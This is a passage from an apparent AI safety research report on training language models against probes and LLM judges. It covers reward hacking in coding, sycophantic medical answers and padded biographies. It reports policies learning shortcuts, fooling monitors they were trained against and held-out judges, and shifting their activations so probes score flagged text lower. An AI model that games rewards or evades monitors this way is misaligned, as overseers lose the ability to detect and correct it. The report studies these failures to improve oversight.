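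Stronger judges held up better, although the test before training did not show this. In that test, the judge GLM 5.1 was slightly less accurate than Qwen3 235B (85.2% against 85.7%), but models trained against GLM 5.1 later solved 19.4% of the problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B and hurt GLM 5.1.

The policy could also mislead judges it had never trained against. In three runs with Qwen3 235B as the monitor, Qwen's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30% to 34%. This weakens the case for training on some measures and reserving others for audits, because the reserved measures may share the weaknesses the policy has learned to exploit.

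### Probes trained on the shortcut itself

A probe trained on the unwanted behaviour misses fewer cases of it than one trained on deception in general. Wong and colleagues let models learn the shortcut in three runs without a monitor, then trained a probe on answers from those models and from the starting model. They used this probe as the penalty in new runs, where it suppressed the shortcut. Before those runs, it had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.84 for the general probe.

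Representation drift is the average difference between the probe's score on the policy's activations and its score on the starting model's activations for the same text. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a negative drift means that the same answer looks less suspicious to the probe than it did before training. In repeats of the three training runs that had supplied the probe's examples, the drift was 0.0. On seven new seeds it was −0.32, about the same as for the general probe (−0.24). A drift of −0.32 would lower a score of 0.75 to 0.43.

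The probe therefore prevented the behaviour on new seeds, but its score no longer fully reflected what it was trained to detect. Only the repeated runs showed neither problem, and a developer can repeat a run only after it has gone wrong. The developer also has to know the shortcut and have labeled examples of it, which is unlikely when nobody can check the answers.

An earlier report on the coding task, *Steering RL Training* (December 2025), found that a real monitor did better than a more accurate artificial one. The real monitor was a linear probe trained on examples of the shortcut, and it was about 80% accurate during training. The model hacked in none of the three runs that used the probe as a penalty, but in one of the three that used an artificial monitor that was 90% accurate and made random errors. The report suggests that the probe may have responded to early signs of the shortcut.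 Three runs are too few to establish that the probe is better, but the result fits the general point that systematic errors can help or hurt, depending on what they are.

### How much pressure to apply

The rewards in the coding task make it possible to calculate when honest work pays. Let s be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, P the size of the penalty and a the accuracy of a monitor with random errors. On average, a shortcut earns 3.5 − aP and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − (1 − a)P. The honest attempt earns more if

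a > 1/2 + 3(1 − s)/(2P).

When shortcuts began to spread, about 35% of honest attempts succeeded. With a penalty of 3 and an accuracy of 90%, a shortcut therefore earned 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25, the figures that Wong and colleagues give. Other values lead to these requirements:

| Penalty | Honest attempts that succeed | Accuracy the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 82.5% |
| 3 | 60% | 70% |
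| 6 | 35% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 35% | Impossible, even at 100% |

By this calculation, the 70% random monitor was too weak to make honesty the higher-reward choice, so it may have matched some of the real monitors because they failed too. The calculation also ignores problems the model cannot solve. Most failed programs earn only 0.5, so on those problems a shortcut worth 0.8 is still the model's best option. *Steering RL Training* describes this as one way a penalty can be too small.

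Wong and colleagues varied the pressure by changing the size of the penalty, the threshold for flagging an answer, and whether the penalty was fixed or rose with the monitor's score. Stronger pressure meant less reward hacking (correlation −0.65), while small or infrequent penalties did not stop the shortcut at all. Stronger pressure from the probe was also weakly correlated with more representation drift (−0.24, where more negative drift means lower scores for the same text). When the penalty rose with the probe's score, up to 6 points, 40% of runs degenerated into answers that did not attempt the problem.

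They also tried screening, which removes flagged answers from the training update instead of penalising them. Screening with a probe eliminated representation drift, but some policies still learned the shortcut by writing text that the probe missed. Even with perfect labels screening out every hack, the policy still hacked in four of ten runs. The remaining answers included attempts at the shortcut that did not count as hacks, for example because the program was also correct, and rewarding those attempts reinforced the behaviour.

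The threshold is hard to set without labels from the task itself. Wong and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged 1%, 5% and 10% of harmless examples in the probe's own data. On the coding problems, the same thresholds flagged 0.8%, 9.6% and 39.7% of harmless answers and caught 13%, 51% and 88% of shortcuts.

In one run with the lowest of these thresholds, the model never took up the shortcut, but training made the probe worse at detecting it. The probe flagged about 60% of the model's answers at first, all of them false alarms, and almost none by the end. When the researchers tested it on examples of the shortcut from other runs, it caught 89% of them before training but only 48% afterwards. Detection fell because the model had escaped the false alarms partly by changing its activations. An overseer who could not check the answers would have seen only that the flags were disappearing.

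### Easier problems

The calculation also predicts that a weaker monitor is enough when honest attempts succeed more often. Wong and colleagues compared three sets of coding problems, of which the starting model solved 20%, 38% and 49%. Without a monitor, all runs hacked on the hardest set and 60% did on the easiest. Shortcuts took over about 70 steps later on the easiest set than on the hardest. Extending the runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the easier problems did not merely delay the shortcut.

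These results fit Nanda's argument that a model is unlikely to learn to fool a monitor if behaving well is easier. But overseers usually need probes for harder problems. If a policy rarely produces good research proposals, training has few of them to reward over convincing bad ones, so it pushes the policy harder toward fooling the monitor.

### Medical advice and padded biographies

The other two tasks are closer to the case of long answers that are hard to check. For each, Wong and colleagues compared a basic monitor with an improved version that flagged more answers and trained on easier prompts. The improved probe screened answers instead of penalising them, and the improved judge was a stronger model.

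In medical chat, a separate judge decided whether an answer agreed with the physician's, and people agreed with it in 48 of 50 cases. The basic probe did not reduce sycophancy. The improved probe cut it by 22.4 percentage points compared with training without a monitor, to about the level of models trained without the loophole, but accuracy on questions with no suggested diagnosis fell by 1.2 points. The improved judge reduced sycophancy by 23.2 points with no loss of accuracy.

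The probe achieved this with an AUROC of only 0.65. At the improved threshold, it caught 75% of sycophantic answers in tests, but it also flagged 48% of the non-sycophantic ones. Discarding that many good answers wastes much of the training data, though the model could still learn from the rest.

The results for biographies were different. A detail score of 1 means the biography makes at least 15 factual claims, and correctness is the share of its claims that a judge found support for in part of the person's Wikipedia article. Scores are averages over ten runs, except for the starting model.

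| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| With the loophole, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Basic probe | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Basic judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Without a monitor, the number of claims rose from four or five per biography to about fourteen, while the share supported by the article fell by half. These correctness scores underestimate the share of true claims, because a true claim counted against the model if the excerpt did not mention it. People who checked 139 claims agreed with the judge on 88.5% of them.

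Wong and colleagues counted a biography as hacked if its detail score was above 0.7 and its correctness below 0.2. The improved judge eliminated the problem, reducing the share of hacked biographies by 86 percentage points, while the improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. The probe had caught 68% of hacked biographies in tests, but it caught only about 30% of those that appeared as the shortcut spread.

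Before training, this probe looked slightly better than the one for medical chat. Its AUROC was 0.68, and its J at the chosen threshold was 0.36, compared with 0.27 for the medical chat probe. Neither number indicated that this probe would fail on biographies and the other would succeed on medical advice.

Prasad and colleagues, by contrast, used probes to reduce false claims in similar text. Their probes were more accurate, their reward came from a frozen model that read the text, and they did not reward the policy for adding claims. Wong and colleagues' task rewarded detail, which conflicted directly with the probe penalty. The comparison does not establish which of these differences mattered most.

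The improved monitors also depended on labels. Wong and colleagues chose the thresholds for the medical and biography probes using answers from the tasks themselves. They could also tell that the padded biographies were bad, because they had measured correctness separately. With all parts of the score weighted equally, the unmonitored models averaged 1.46 and those trained with the improved judge averaged 1.25. An overseer who saw only these totals would have preferred the padded biographies, in which one claim in nine had support.

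### Why the studies disagree about drift

In the coding runs with a probe penalty, the policy first learned to write shortcuts that the probe already scored too low. Its activations began to drift only after shortcuts had become common, and the probe then scored the same text even lower. Wong and colleagues conclude that an ordinary penalty can cause drift even when no gradient passes through the probe. Fel and colleagues found that the original probe stayed largely reliable under this kind of penalty.

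Training that passes gradients through a fixed probe is less disputed. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that the loss from such a probe can fall to zero while the model still complies with harmful requests. As in Fel and colleagues' experiments, new probes could still detect harmfulness in the activations.

The two studies of ordinary penalties differ in several ways:

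| | Wong and colleagues, coding | Fel and colleagues, forbidden file | Fel and colleagues, harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live reader | Attention probe with a hidden layer | Linear direction | Linear direction or linear probe |
| Honest alternative | Hard, with 20% of problems solved at the start | Easy to discover | Refusing or answering safely |
| Role of the score | Penalty as large as the reward for a correct program | Smaller penalty that shrinks when answers earn similar rewards | The whole reward, apart from a limit on how far the policy can move |
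| Change in the original probe | Average score fell by 0.24 | Balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.87–0.90 | AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.84–0.86 |

The results disagree partly because the studies used different measures. If every answer's score falls by 0.24, the AUROC stays the same, but many shortcuts drop below the threshold and escape the penalty. The results for the forbidden file are also less reassuring than they sound, because the probe's error rate rose at least fivefold, from 2% to between 10% and 13%. Fel and colleagues tested their probe on text from the starting model, whereas Wong and colleagues mainly tracked the answers the policy wrote during training. This difference in text cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Wong and colleagues' probe also got much worse on a fixed set of shortcuts in the run that appeared successful.

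Training pressure probably explains more. With the forbidden file, cheating almost vanished within about ten updates. Most answers then earned similar rewards, and the penalty shrank. In the coding runs, shortcuts persisted, so the penalty kept acting on the policy for hundreds of steps. In the run without shortcuts, false alarms also kept the penalty active. In the experiments on harmless answers, the score supplied the whole reward, which should also have created strong pressure. However, the researchers refitted the live direction after every update, so a policy had little to gain by moving away from the original direction. They also tested a linear probe as an ordinary reward, but for only 50 updates.

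None of this explains how a penalty without gradients moves the activations. Learning the shortcut cannot be enough to cause the drift, because policies trained with screening learned it without any drift. The drift was concentrated near the layer that the probe read. It was large at layer 22, smaller at layer 18 and absent at layer 9, and the scores at two later layers rose slightly. The activations the probe reads may also help determine the next words, in which case making flagged text less likely would change those activations too. It is also unclear why the probe trained on the shortcut drifted on new seeds, where it had suppressed the behaviour, but stayed fixed on the old ones. To separate these causes, researchers could run both kinds of penalty on the same task for the same length of time, and report threshold errors as well as AUROC.

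Developers can measure drift without labels by comparing the probe's scores for the same text in the starting model and the current policy. This works as well for research proposals as for code. It would have exposed the drift in the coding run where the flags disappeared, but it cannot detect text exploitation.
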